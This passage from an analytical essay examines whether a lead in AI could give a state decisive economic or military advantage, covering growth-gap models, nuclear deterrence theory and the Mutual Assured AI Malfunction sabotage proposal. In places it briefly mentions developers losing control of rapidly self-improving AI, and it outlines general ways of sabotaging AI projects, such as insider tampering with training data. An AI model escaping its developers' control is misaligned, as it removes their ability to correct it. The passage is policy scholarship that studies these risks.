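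The model has two blocs, a leader and a follower. It tracks the gaps between them in AI quality, AI deployment, computing hardware, and other capital, which together determine the gap in income per person. Better AI encourages wider deployment, which produces experience that improves the AI further. Hardware limits how much AI a bloc can deploy, and higher income pays for more of it. Copying counteracts these effects by helping the follower catch up.

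When hardware is plentiful and the leader's initial head start is over, two equations decide whether the gaps close:

change in *x* per year = *ax* + *bz*

change in *z* per year = *cx* + *dz*

Here *x* is the technology gap and *z* is the deployment gap, both on a logarithmic scale where zero means parity. The coefficients *a* and *d* are the rates at which each gap would grow or shrink on its own. The strength of the feedback from deployment to technology is *b*, and from technology to deployment it is *c*. The blocs converge only if *a* + *d* is negative and *ad* is greater than *bc*.

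Suppose *a* and *d* are both −0.2, so each gap shrinks by itself, and *ad* is 0.04. If *b* and *c* are both 0.1, *bc* is 0.01, which is less than *ad*, and the blocs converge. If *b* and *c* are both 0.3, *bc* is 0.09, which is more than *ad*, and the lead keeps growing even though the follower keeps copying the leader's technology. Sytsma calls this a development flywheel. When hardware is scarce, investment can create a similar loop, in which the leader spends its extra income on chips and data centres, which let it deploy more AI and earn still more.

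In an intelligence explosion, *a* is positive because better AI helps the leader improve its AI further. Sytsma assumes that *d* is always negative, so *ad* is also negative and the blocs cannot converge. Slow investment delays the growth of the income gap but does not prevent it.

### What the simulations found

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. He gave the leader a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and let investment respond either quickly or slowly. He counted how often the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. A leader starting from parity would have to grow about 26 percentage points faster than the follower every year to reach that ratio.

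The blocs converged in about a fifth of the runs, whatever the head start. The share of runs that reached a hundredfold gap ranged from 39%, with a three-month head start and slow investment, to 62%, with a 24-month head start and fast investment. When the blocs diverged but did not reach that gap, the leader was on average only about 30% richer after 20 years.

These shares depend on the range Sytsma chose for *a*, so they are not probabilities. He drew *a* from −0.30 to 0.50, which meant that about five runs in eight had an intelligence explosion and were bound to diverge. To set the upper limit, he assumed that a quarter of the speedup from automated AI research would be unavailable to the follower. He offers no evidence for that fraction, which is close to being the point in dispute.

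Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 (96%) had an intelligence explosion. Investment in hardware drove the gap in 80 of the others, and the development flywheel alone drove it in the remaining two. More than three-quarters of the runs with an intelligence explosion ended in extreme dominance, compared with about one in 18 of those without. These shares depend on the range Sytsma drew from, so the simulations are weak evidence of how likely such dominance is. They do suggest that it depends mainly on whether a lead in AI widens by itself faster than others can copy it.

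Sytsma also tested policies a follower could adopt once the leader was five times as rich. "Full-stack denial" restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and slows its construction of data centres. "Ecosystem containment" uses technical standards and purchasing rules to keep other countries from adopting the leader's AI. The table gives the share of runs in which each policy prevented a hundredfold gap.

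| Follower's policy | With an intelligence explosion | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Medium denial | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Strong denial | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Weak containment | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| Medium containment | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| Strong containment | 0.8% | 19.3% |

Acting earlier helped most in an intelligence explosion. In that case, strong denial prevented extreme dominance about 25% of the time if the follower started early, about twice as often as when it waited for a fivefold gap. Sytsma concludes that timing matters more than strength. This conclusion fits the intelligence explosion better than the slower cases, where strong denial worked nearly as well after a moderate delay and weak denial often failed. The percentages for the slower cases also come from only about 80 runs.

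In a summary also titled *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma gives the median time to a hundredfold gap as about 10 years with an intelligence explosion and 14.5 years without one. A follower would then have time to respond, but would also need the means. Denying the leader what it needs would resemble the export controls the United States now imposes on China, which work because America and its allies control machines that China cannot yet replace. A follower with a fifth of the leader's income might control nothing the leader needed.

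The model assumes that AI can replace human labour completely. Sytsma shows that if people remain useful for some work, a lead can still become decisive, although the timing changes. The model leaves out alliances and the possibility that the leader loses control of its AI. It also assumes that the feedbacks stay equally strong however wide the gap becomes. If copying became easier as the leader pulled further ahead, a lead that grows without limit in the model could level off, though perhaps at a very high level.

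### Whether wealth becomes command

Both arguments are about income, and Sytsma says explicitly that a decisive economic advantage does not imply the power to coerce anyone. The largest economies have not always dominated the world. According to *Share of the World's GDP, 1CE*, China and India together produced about half of the world's output until the early nineteenth century, but they did not rule the world, and by then a British trading company governed much of India. Most of their output was food for very large populations, so they had less to spend on armies than the total suggests. An economy run by AI might have a far larger surplus.

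A very rich leader could gain great power over countries without nuclear weapons. It could buy their companies, make them dependent on its AI and then threaten to cut them off, or build an army they could not resist. But a nuclear power could refuse its demands and accept being poor. The American economy is more than ten times the size of Russia's at market exchange rates and around a thousand times the size of North Korea's, yet American sanctions did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine or make North Korea give up its nuclear weapons. Before 1945, a state with such a small economy could not have built an army large enough to hold off a great power. Now a modest nuclear arsenal can hold one off, if enough of the weapons would survive an attack.

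The best reply is that a rich enough leader might be able to buy defences against the arsenal. Suppose the leader's income is 100 times its rival's, and the rival spends 5% of its own income on missiles. Even if defences cost 20 times as much as the missiles they had to stop, the leader could pay for them with 1% of its income. At present, attackers can defeat missile defences partly because extra warheads and decoys are cheaper than extra interceptors. A hundredfold lead in income would remove that advantage. The leader would still need defences that worked against nearly every warhead, and it could not buy those if nobody knew how to make them.

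Growth would give the leader more money and more years for that task, but the rival would have those years too. It might attack while it still could, or enlarge its arsenal. Its share of world output would shrink, but as long as its economy grew at all, it could afford more submarines every year.

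## The view that a leader could destroy civilisation but not rule or deter

A leader could have the world's best weapons and largest economy and still be unable to disarm its last nuclear rivals. This suggests a bleaker view of technological leads, in which a very large lead would give its owner the power to end civilisation, but not to govern other countries or even to make them leave it alone.

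### The argument step by step

No single author seems to have made the whole case. The following version is a reconstruction from writers who each make part of it.

1. A large enough technological lead would let an actor build weapons that could destroy civilisation.
2. The leader's defences would be leaky, so its rivals, including weak ones, could still hurt it badly.
3. Weapons this destructive would also harm the leader directly, even if nobody fired back.
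4. The leader would therefore ruin itself by carrying out a threat to use them. Its rivals would know this and would not believe the threat.
5. An actor can rule or deter armed rivals only if it can disarm them or make threats that they believe.
6. The leader's knowledge would leak, so its rivals would catch up before it found a way to disarm them or a weapon it could safely use.

Conclusion: the leader could destroy civilisation, but it could neither rule its rivals nor deter them.

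*Nanotechnology and International Security*, a draft paper from the late 1990s, comes closest to the full argument. It considers how war would change if advanced AI and self-copying machines could manufacture weapons in almost any quantity. The author says killing is easy but that it is hard "to kill with impunity when your enemy is well armed and numerous". A germ designed to kill people with certain genes would endanger its creators, and a single warhead that got past a missile defence could do unacceptable damage. A country that won the race to this technology would lead by a few years at most.

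But Pimpale does not reach the reconstructed conclusion. Pimpale grants that a country with a big enough lead could probably disarm every rival, perhaps with few casualties, and doubts only that any country will ever be that far ahead. The paper also lists retaliation and leaking secrets among the standard criticisms of decisive strategic advantage, but Pimpale does not infer from them that a leader would be unable to deter anyone.

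### Three meanings of "leaky"

The argument uses the idea of a leak in three ways, and each supports a different conclusion.

Knowledge leakage is the spread of the leader's technology through theft, defection, publication, trade or imitation. It makes lasting rule harder because it shortens the lead. It matters much less to a leader that can act quickly. If the leader could disarm its rivals in a month, it would not care that they would have caught up in a year. Leakage also does little to weaken deterrence, because a country keeps its own weapons when a rival copies them. A partial leak can even strengthen deterrence, since rivals have to know about a weapon before they can fear it, but it weakens deterrence if they learn from it how to build a countermeasure.

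Blowback is the harm that a weapon does to its user, apart from any retaliation. A disease might spread back to the country that released it, or smoke from burning cities might ruin the attacker's own harvests. Blowback makes some weapons unusable even against an enemy that cannot fight back. The amount of blowback depends on the weapon, and a guided bomb that destroys one command post causes almost none.

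A leaky defence stops most of an attack but lets some of it through. If a country with such a defence tried to conquer a nuclear-armed state, retaliation would do it too much damage for conquest to be worthwhile. Weak states can also gain leverage over a strong one whose defence is leaky. American officials worried about such leverage when they argued for missile defences. Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, quotes Walter Slocombe, a defence official in the Clinton administration, who feared that without defences, potential aggressors might think they could make the United States abandon its commitments by threatening its cities. Yet a country with a leaky defence can still deter others. In the Cold War neither superpower could protect its cities, and each is widely thought to have deterred the other.

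Leaks of one kind or another could prevent lasting rule, the use of the most destructive weapons, and the easy conquest of a nuclear power. But no such leak shows by itself that a leader could not deter an attack. That part of the conclusion depends on the claim that nobody would believe the leader's threats.

### Why the power to kill everyone wins so little

Ruling people requires their cooperation, and force alone cannot produce it. Schelling gives the example of a police officer who can knock a man unconscious but then has to carry him to jail. To make the man walk there, the officer uses a hold that hurts until he comes along. A world ruler would have the same problem, because collecting taxes and running factories require living people.

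The hold works because the officer can apply a little pain, stop, and apply more, and because the man believes the pain will stop if he walks. A weapon that could only destroy civilisation would not work this way, because its owner could not use a little of it as a warning or spare the countries that obeyed.

Schelling nevertheless thought that great destructive power could be useful. He read the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki as a threat aimed at the survivors in Tokyo, who could avoid further bombing by surrendering. The United States could destroy one city and then wait for Japan's response, and Japan could not hit American cities in return. A leader in that position can coerce as well as destroy. The reconstructed argument applies to a leader whose weapons are too destructive to use in small amounts, or whose victims can hit back.

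Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at RAND, imagined the extreme case in his book *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), part of which appears in *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014). He supposed that a country might build a device that could kill everyone on Earth for about $10 billion. It could bury the device thousands of feet underground and connect it to a computer with sensors all over the United States. If the sensors detected, say, five nuclear explosions on American soil, the computer would set off the device, and nobody could stop it. Kahn was using this Doomsday Machine to mock the orthodox belief that any nuclear war would be total and automatic, and he did not want anyone to build it.

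The Hudson Institute lists Kahn's six criteria for a good deterrent: it should be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, not prone to accidents, and controllable. The Doomsday Machine would be frightening. It would be inexorable and persuasive because no president could lose his nerve and call it off. It would be cheap because $10 billion was about a fifth of what the United States spent on defence each year. But a coding error might set it off, and nobody could control what happened next. Kahn accepted that the machine would give deterrence the best possible chance of working, but he rejected it because any failure "kills too many people and kills them too automatically".

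Putting a person in charge would reduce the risk of a computer error but make the threat harder to believe, because that person would have to choose to kill everyone, including his own family. A threat of total destruction therefore tends to be either hard to believe or hard to control. Kahn thought that even reliable human control would not make the machine acceptable, and that neither the United States nor NATO would spend billions to give a few individuals the power of life and death over the whole world.

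The difficulty grows when the owner wants to do more than prevent a direct attack. Kahn also imagined a "Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machine", in which a computer would monitor world affairs and blow up the world if it detected the Soviet Union violating a criminal code written by the United States. A would-be world ruler would need something like this, because the code could forbid research laboratories as well as invasions. Kahn expected the Soviets to rush to build their own machine. Each side's code would probably begin by forbidding the other side to have one, so the two codes could not both be obeyed. A rival could also test the machine with a trivial violation, and an owner who could switch it off would surely do so.

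Kahn distinguished both devices from a "Homicide Pact Machine", which would ensure that each side destroyed the other if deterrence failed. He noted that policymakers found this less bizarre because they would be killed by enemy retaliation rather than by blowback from their own weapons. Governments have lived with the risk of retaliation for decades, but Kahn found that almost everyone rejected the Doomsday Machine. He had once avoided discussing it because he feared that a colonel might draw up an official requirement for one.

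Pimpale's requirement of political will excludes such weapons, because an option an actor would never use can hardly give it a decisive advantage. This is right if everyone knows the actor would never use it, but rivals seldom know that, and a small chance of total destruction might be enough to deter them from something they had little reason to do anyway.

### When a threat is worth making

Suppose that a leader makes a demand, backed by a threat. If the rival complies, the leader gains 10. If the rival refuses, there is a probability of 0.2 that the leader punishes it, and punishing it costs the leader 100 through retaliation or blowback. If the leader does not punish the rival, it neither gains nor loses. Let *r* be the chance that the rival refuses. The leader's expected gain from making the threat is then:

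10(1 − *r*) − 0.2 × 100 × *r* = 10 − 30*r*

This is positive only if *r* is less than one third. Even if the leader can destroy the rival completely, it should make the threat only if it is at least two-thirds sure that the rival will give in.

The probability of punishment is only 0.2 because a calm leader would have no reason to punish a rival that had already refused. Doing so would lose the leader 100 and gain it nothing. The 0.2 is the chance that the leader punishes anyway, out of anger, by accident, or because it has committed itself in advance. A Doomsday Machine would raise this probability to 1. The rival would then be more afraid, but the leader would be certain to lose 100 if the rival refused, so the threat would be worth making only if the chance of refusal were below 1 in 11.

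Now suppose the leader builds defences, so that it would lose only 5 by punishing the rival, instead of 100. Its expected gain becomes 10 − 11*r*, which is positive if *r* is less than 10/11. The threat is now worth making even if the rival will probably refuse. It is also easier to believe, because the leader has much less to lose by carrying it out.

Whether the rival gives in also depends on the size of the demand. If punishment would do the rival 1,000 units of harm, a one-in-five chance of it is equivalent to a loss of 200. The rival should give up a disputed island that it values at 50, but not its independence, which it values at 500. The leader could therefore win several concessions and still be unable to rule. It would also have to guess how much the rival valued each thing, and a wrong guess could start a war.

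### Damage that the attacker cannot exploit

Unlike a Doomsday Machine, a cyberattack can be small and need not poison anyone's air or soil. But Erik Gartzke argues in *The Myth of Cyberwar* (2013) that cyberattacks gain very little by themselves, because most of the damage is temporary. Engineers repair power grids and reopen airports. Once the victim has recovered, the balance of power is much as it was before, though the victim is angry and more careful.

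Gartzke illustrates this with Pearl Harbor. Japan attacked the American fleet in 1941 to gain time to seize oil fields in Southeast Asia and fortify the western Pacific before negotiating a settlement. If its bombs had disabled the ships for only hours, days or perhaps weeks, the attack would have been worth making only as a prelude to an invasion of the American mainland, and Japan had no serious plan for one. Because cyberattacks also do temporary damage, they can prepare the way for an army but cannot replace it.

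Gartzke also thinks that cyberweapons make poor threats because a rival that has seen proof of one can protect itself, as with Pimpale's covert capabilities. He calls them "use and lose" capabilities. By contrast, the United States revealed its stealth aircraft in the 1990s without losing much of their military value, because other countries were slow to develop countermeasures.

This helps the reconstructed argument in some cases but not others. A leader with a strong army could shut down a weak country's communications and then invade it, which is why Gartzke expects cyberwar to favour countries that are already powerful. Against a nuclear power it did not dare invade, the leader could cause severe short-term disruption but could not exploit it. A company or an AI system without an army would have the same problem against almost any country.

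Gartzke wrote in 2013, and a large lead in AI might overcome the limits he described. An AI system that kept finding new weaknesses could reveal one as proof and hold the rest in reserve. It could also attack again each time the victim recovered, making temporary damage effectively permanent. The victim would then have a reason to give in, though a nuclear-armed victim would also have a reason to escalate.

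### Counterattack without nuclear weapons

A leader could defeat the armies of most countries, which have no nuclear weapons, but this would not necessarily protect it from harm. Schelling points out that opposing powers to hurt do not cancel out as opposing armies can. In the 1940s, Jewish armed groups in Palestine could not expel the British, but they caused enough pain and fear through terrorism to influence the British decision to leave. In Algeria, the French army tried to turn the war into a contest of strength, which it could have won. But the nationalists lived among the people they attacked, and French troops could not keep the two apart. The war became a contest over who could endure the suffering longer, and France eventually withdrew.

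These groups made foreign rule too hard to sustain, but they did not threaten the survival of Britain or France, which could both withdraw home. Their success is evidence that a strong state can fail to govern a weaker people, but not that it must fail to deter an attack on its own territory. A leader with far better surveillance might also find such groups before they could act, and a leader willing to kill whole populations would not need their cooperation. Schelling observes that the United States could have exterminated the defenceless population of Japan in 1945 without nuclear weapons, though it had no reason to.

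Future groups might do far more damage. A leader whose economy and armed forces ran on computers would have more for saboteurs to attack, and if its own inventions leaked, small groups might acquire weapons that only great powers have now. The leader would have to guard against every kind of attack, because a group would need only one to succeed. If twenty groups each had an independent 1% chance each year of getting a major attack past the leader's defences, the chance of at least one success within ten years would be about 87%.

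Deterrence works badly against such groups if the leader cannot identify them, or if they do not care about the people and places it could threaten. But the groups would struggle to get what they wanted from the leader. Gartzke notes that victims of anonymous attackers have nobody to surrender to, and that a victim may ignore the attackers' demands or break its promises once it has fixed the weakness they exploited. He also warns against assuming that people who can attack will do so. Almost any driver could kill a pedestrian, but hardly any want to. An unpopular world ruler would have more reason to worry, because many people would have a motive to attack it.

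### Why a leader that cannot compel might still deter

The reconstructed argument is inconsistent about deterrence. It assumes that rivals can restrain the leader by threatening to retaliate, even though retaliating might destroy the rivals themselves. If nobody believed such threats, the leader could ignore its rivals' weapons and conquer them. But if the leader does believe them, its rivals have just as much reason to believe similar threats from the leader.

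Such a threat is believable when the side making it would lose more by backing down than by carrying it out. It need not hurt the enemy more than it hurts that side, as Slantchev argues in his lecture on credible commitments. Suppose that a small country would lose 80 by fighting an invader and 90 by surrendering. It will fight, even if the invader would lose only 30, so an invader that expects to gain 20 from the conquest should stay at home. A state defending its survival is usually in the small country's position, but a state that wants others to close their laboratories can drop the demand and be no worse off than before.

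The earlier example shows the same difference. Suppose the leader wants to prevent an attack that would otherwise come, and preventing it is worth 1,000 instead of 10. If the other numbers are unchanged, the threat is worth making unless the rival is more than 98% likely to attack anyway. The leader has the same weapons, faces the same losses and is as likely to carry out its threat as before, so the different result comes only from the change in its aim.

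A leader could also make its threats more credible. Slantchev describes three methods: limiting one's own freedom to back down, changing future payoffs so that backing down would leave one worse off, and manipulating risk. A government might station troops where an attack would kill them, stake its reputation on a promise, or raise its forces to an alert level at which events could get out of hand. McDermott adds that emotions can bring chance into nuclear bargaining in ways that theories of rational deterrence do not predict. A government whose cities had just burned might retaliate even if it had nothing left to gain, and an attacker would have to allow for that.

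A leader able to destroy civilisation might still fail to deter its rivals. Its threat will not stop a rival from stealing designs or moving a border by a kilometre. Enemies might also be able to destroy the leader's superior weapons before it used them. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, Washington promised to match or exceed Soviet technology. In RAND's *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, the strategist Albert Wohlstetter wrote that he thought this response confused having better weapons with being able to deter. A single outdated atomic bomb, dropped from an obsolete aircraft, might destroy a great many supersonic jets and missiles on the ground.

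Wohlstetter's point is the best support for the claim that a leader might be unable to deter. If its advanced weapons all depended on a few data centres, a backward rival might think it could destroy those centres first. But the leader could reduce this risk by spreading out its forces, hiding them, or keeping some of its older nuclear weapons. The United States, for example, would still have its missile submarines if it took the lead in AI. A leader that never had nuclear weapons, such as a company, would be much more exposed.

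### How a leader might make its power usable

The argument that a leader could not compel its rivals is stronger, but it assumes that the leader's most powerful weapons are also its most destructive ones. Better technology often makes weapons more precise. Pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, suggests that improved guidance could let an attacker destroy a rival's nuclear forces with very small warheads, which might reduce civilian deaths from millions to tens of thousands. The lower death toll might make leaders consider an attack they would otherwise have dismissed, even though it would not make the attack more technically feasible.

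Precise weapons would also let the leader inflict pain in small amounts, as Schelling's police officer does. Powell (1989), in *Nuclear Deterrence and the Strategy of Limited Retaliation*, models a contest in which each state inflicts limited damage to make its threats of further punishment more credible. He finds that states prefer relatively small and less destructive options. A leader might disable one naval base, wait for a response, and then disable another. But a nuclear-armed rival could destroy one of the leader's bases in return, so limited attacks help the leader most if it can also limit the retaliation.

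Much therefore depends on defences. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that a state with truly effective missile defence could strike first without fear of retaliation, even if its strike missed some of the enemy's weapons. In the worked example, such defences cut the leader's cost from 100 to 5. But they would have to stop more than missiles. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* lists smuggled weapons and coastal torpedoes among the things an attacker would have to neutralise.

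A perfect defence may be impossible, even for an actor with a large technological lead. *MAD with Aliens?* (2013) considers an even larger technological gap, in which one civilisation contemplates destroying another in a different star system. The paper assumes that technology has practical limits and that every defence sometimes fails. It concludes that the attacker would have to be almost certain of destroying its victim's ability to retaliate, since survivors in distant space habitats or on ships that had already left might strike back. An attacker on Earth that only wanted to disarm its rival might accept less certainty, especially if it expected retaliation to destroy one of its cities rather than its whole civilisation.

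Automatic retaliation would be another way to make the leader's threats believable. An AI system might detect a violation and impose a fixed, limited penalty, without waiting for a frightened president to decide. This would be far less dangerous than Kahn's machine, because a mistake would destroy a factory rather than the world. It could also deter small violations, which a threat of total destruction cannot. But the system would still have to tell a deliberate violation from an accident. If a rival built a similar system, each penalty could trigger another until the two systems had started a war that neither government wanted. To prevent this, the leader would have to demand that its rivals not build one, and they might refuse.

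Theorists of nuclear crises disagree about how much military superiority helps if the leader still has no reliable defence. In standard accounts of brinkmanship, each side raises the risk of war until one gives way, and the more determined side wins. The military balance has almost no effect on the result in these accounts, although Powell notes that this is largely an assumption. In his own model, a challenger can use more military power by accepting more risk, and it uses less when the defender is likely to be more determined. On this model, a lead would help least against a country fighting for its independence. However, a memo published by the Stanton Foundation, based on 54 nuclear crises, argues that states with nuclear superiority are more likely to win because they are willing to hold out a little longer.

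Aschenbrenner expects a large lead to remove most of these obstacles at once. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, also thinks that a large gap could let one nuclear power disarm another without devastating retaliation. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, whom Luisa Rodriguez interviewed, say that if AI undermines nuclear deterrence, a state could become unrivalled in its ability to coerce and dominate others.

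*Nanotechnology and International Security* accepts the same condition but doubts that any country will get far enough ahead to meet it. A nuclear power that fell behind could build more warheads, hide them better, and find new ways to deliver them. The author expects rivals to do this before they know whether the leader can disarm them, because the fear of being disarmed would be enough to start an arms race.

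## The view that seeking a decisive lead invites attack

A country that fears being disarmed can build more warheads, or it can attack before the leader is ready. An attack made because the attacker expects its enemy to be stronger later is called preventive. Some Americans called for one against the Soviet Union in the years after 1945. If AI seems likely to give one country a decisive strategic advantage, its rivals might reason the same way, and the leader could be at war before it gained anything from its lead.

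### Why a rival might fight before it falls behind

Both sides would usually be better off with a bargain than with a war. The leader could promise to leave its rival alone if the rival agreed not to attack. But the rival would have to hold off now, while it could still fight, and trust the leader not to break its promise later, when nobody could punish it.

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, give two reasons why such a promise is hard to believe. First, the leader's power would grow, so a penalty that would hurt it today might be trivial once AI had enlarged its economy many times over. Second, its intentions might change, either because a new government takes office or because great power changes the people who hold it.

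Suppose that domination would do the rival 1,000 units of harm, that a war would do it 200, and that the war has an even chance of stopping the leader's project. Let *p* be the chance that the leader will dominate the rival if the rival does nothing. On average, fighting prevents 0.5 × *p* × 1,000 units of harm, so the rival should fight if *p* is above 40%. If sabotage would do the rival only 20 units of harm and works just as often, it is worth trying whenever *p* is above 4%. A rival that thinks domination is too unlikely to justify war might therefore still try to sabotage the leader's computers.

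Because *p* is only what the rival believes, a leader could provoke an attack by seeming close to an advantage that is technically impossible. A company could also provoke an attack this way, without its government's help. Patell and Guest note that when Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program mastered the board game Go, Chinese military researchers linked its abilities to the power of the American state.

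Scholars disagree about how likely such a war is. Patell and Guest place *Superintelligence Strategy* at the high end of the range of views and a 2025 paper by Burdette and colleagues at the low end.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues try to turn this danger into a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Under MAIM, if any state makes an aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence, its rivals sabotage the project. Because every state expects this, none makes the bid.

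The name echoes mutual assured destruction, but under MAIM rivals would act before the project was finished instead of retaliating afterwards. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, adds that MAIM does not depend on identifying the saboteur, because a state has less reason to start a project it expects to lose, whoever destroys it.

They most want to deter "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with no human involvement. Rivals would first spy on such a project, and might then sabotage it covertly, for instance by having an insider tamper with the training data. If that failed, they could launch open cyberattacks on the cooling systems or power supply of its data centres. Bombing the data centres would be the last resort short of a wider war.

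Hendrycks and colleagues expect these threats to work because AI projects are easy to damage. The most advanced systems need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings whose size and heat make them hard to put underground. Security at most laboratories is lax. The best chips come from supply chains that a powerful state could block for months or years. A country could fix these weaknesses, but doing so would take time and money away from its research.

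States that are far behind would have the most reason to use such methods. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a short public statement of the proposal, suggests that Washington might threaten cyberattacks if Beijing were about to reach superintelligence, and that Vladimir Putin, who has little chance of reaching it first, might make the same threat against the United States. Hendrycks and Khoja add that Russia might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their best models.

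Under the proposal, states would also make sabotage less dangerous by discussing which research they would not tolerate, building data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people, and eventually letting inspectors in. As with nuclear weapons in the Cold War, each side would be safer if it stayed vulnerable, so states would avoid protecting their projects so heavily that rivals thought they were preparing a bid for dominance.

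### Whether the loss of a project is enough to deter

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND doubt that the threat of sabotage would stop a determined state. As Hendrycks and Khoja quote them, a state that gives up its project loses essentially as much as one whose rivals destroy it, so it might as well try. For example, if a state would gain 1,000 from superintelligence and lose 50 in a failed attempt, trying is worthwhile as long as its chance of escaping sabotage is above about 5%.

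Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would be useful even then. The state would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow its research, and it might choose methods that alarmed its rivals less. If it refused to negotiate and carried on, its rivals would know what it intended and could consider stronger measures. They do not believe that a state expecting all this would pursue dominance regardless of the consequences. This is plausible, but it makes the prospect of a wider conflict the final deterrent to a determined state, and MAIM is meant to avoid such a conflict.

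### Whether rivals would know when to act

A state can sabotage a project in time only if it knows how far along the project is. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that a state often would not know this. Spies can track chips and data centres, but progress also comes from better algorithms and more efficient ways of learning from data, which are much harder to see. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations in January 2025.

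Arnold describes two opposite mistakes the United States might make. It might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud-computing service and attack what it wrongly took for a superintelligence project. Or it might miss a new kind of model and do nothing until China was dominant. Trying harder to avoid one mistake makes the other more likely. Suppose there is a 2% chance in any year that a rival is making a real bid for dominance. American intelligence detects 90% of real bids, but raises a false alarm in 5% of the years without one. Then nearly three-quarters of its alarms are false.

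A government might attack because it feared its rival would attack first, and the rival might expect this. Spying could also increase tension, since a spy who can check on a project can usually steal from it.

Hendrycks, who edits the magazine that published Arnold's article, agrees with Khoja that all this makes war more likely, but they attribute the risk to the race for superintelligence rather than to MAIM. They are right that states would spy on and misjudge each other even without MAIM. But a government that has prepared sabotage and announced when it would carry it out may act on a false alarm that it would otherwise have investigated.

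David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) suggests that AI research could become fully autonomous and produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too soon for rivals to react. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put this at months to years. If progress proved faster, they would want states to agree on an earlier threshold and verify that nobody crossed it.

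They also deny that the threshold has to be exact. American generals have said that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. The generals have not said how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival seems willing to test the threat. But a laboratory could cross a threshold in AI research without anyone outside knowing, whereas everybody notices when a power grid fails.

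### Whether sabotage would only cause delay

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* mentions an earlier proposal of this kind. In 2023 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky called for an international ban on developing more advanced AI, and said governments should be willing to enforce it by bombing a rogue data centre. Such a plan depends on dangerous progress requiring something that outsiders can find and destroy.

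That may be true only for a while. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that bombing a data centre does not stop people from improving algorithms and chips, or from learning to train one system across many sites. If better algorithms halved the required computing power every year, a project that needs 100,000 chips today could manage with about 3,000 in five years, and a government could hide those much more easily. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM is temporary and want it to hold for some years, until states can replace it with verified agreements.

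Cyberattacks might stop working sooner. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect important projects to improve their security, perhaps by using AI to find and fix weaknesses. They note that even states with strong cyber forces have carried out few very damaging cyberattacks in wartime. If spies and hackers could no longer do enough harm, rivals would have to choose between launching missiles and doing nothing. That would be a serious problem for a plan that relies on small steps to make a state's warnings clear before it does anything drastic.

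A missile strike on an American or Chinese data centre would also be an attack on a nuclear power, which might retaliate. Rehman and colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the bid for dominance is the coercive act and that sabotage is self-defence. They expect other governments to accept this view eventually, as they came to accept mutual assured destruction, which would have seemed absurd in 1930. But the country under attack would decide whether to retaliate, and it would be the least likely to accept that the attack was self-defence.

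*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, questions whether China or the United States could get far enough ahead to justify such risks, since the two are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that autonomous AI research could turn a gap of months into an overwhelming one. A government that was unsure which side was right might attack as a precaution.

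### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman use the danger of attack to argue against racing at all. They do not claim that superintelligence would be decisive. They accept, for the sake of argument, what advocates of an American "Manhattan Project" for AI believe, and conclude that a race would be self-defeating:

1. A race makes sense only if superintelligence would let the winner overcome its rivals' nuclear deterrents, and only if states know this.
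2. A rival that knows this will see the leader's project as a threat to its survival, so it will try to steal the technology or stop the project by force.
3. The leader can get so far ahead only if its AI improves extremely fast, which is when its developers are most likely to lose control of it.
4. If they do keep control, the few people in charge of the AI will be able to overpower their own country's institutions.

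Conclusion: the beliefs that make the race seem necessary also imply that it will probably endanger what the state hoped to protect.

The second step leaves the leader with a dilemma. If its rivals can steal its research, they will keep up, and the leader will have no decisive lead. If they cannot steal it, they have more reason to attack.

Katzke and Futerman consider three reasons rivals might not attack. Rivals might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then there would be no race to win. The leader might hide its project, but that would be difficult because it would need enormous data centres. Or rivals might hold off because they expected to win themselves. The race would then have to be very close, and the leader would not have time for the safety pause that Aschenbrenner hopes a long lead would allow.

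The argument is persuasive against anyone who is certain that superintelligence would be decisive, but less so against someone who thinks it might be and wants insurance in case it is. It also assumes that rivals would be willing to attack a nuclear power. Katzke and Futerman suggest that a rival might expect to keep a cyberattack or conventional strike limited, and they cite a war game about an AI race in which countries that fell behind regularly resorted to military conflict. The war game is weak evidence because players do not risk losing their own cities.

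### Whether racing is worth the risk

Advocates of a race often describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman think it is a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back as long as the other does too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from a prisoner's dilemma and revise it. The table shows how much each outcome is worth to a state in the two arguments.

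| Outcome | Katzke and Futerman | Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum |
|---|---|---|
| Neither state races | 10 | 3 |
| Only this state races | 2 | 3 |
| Both states race | 1 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 |

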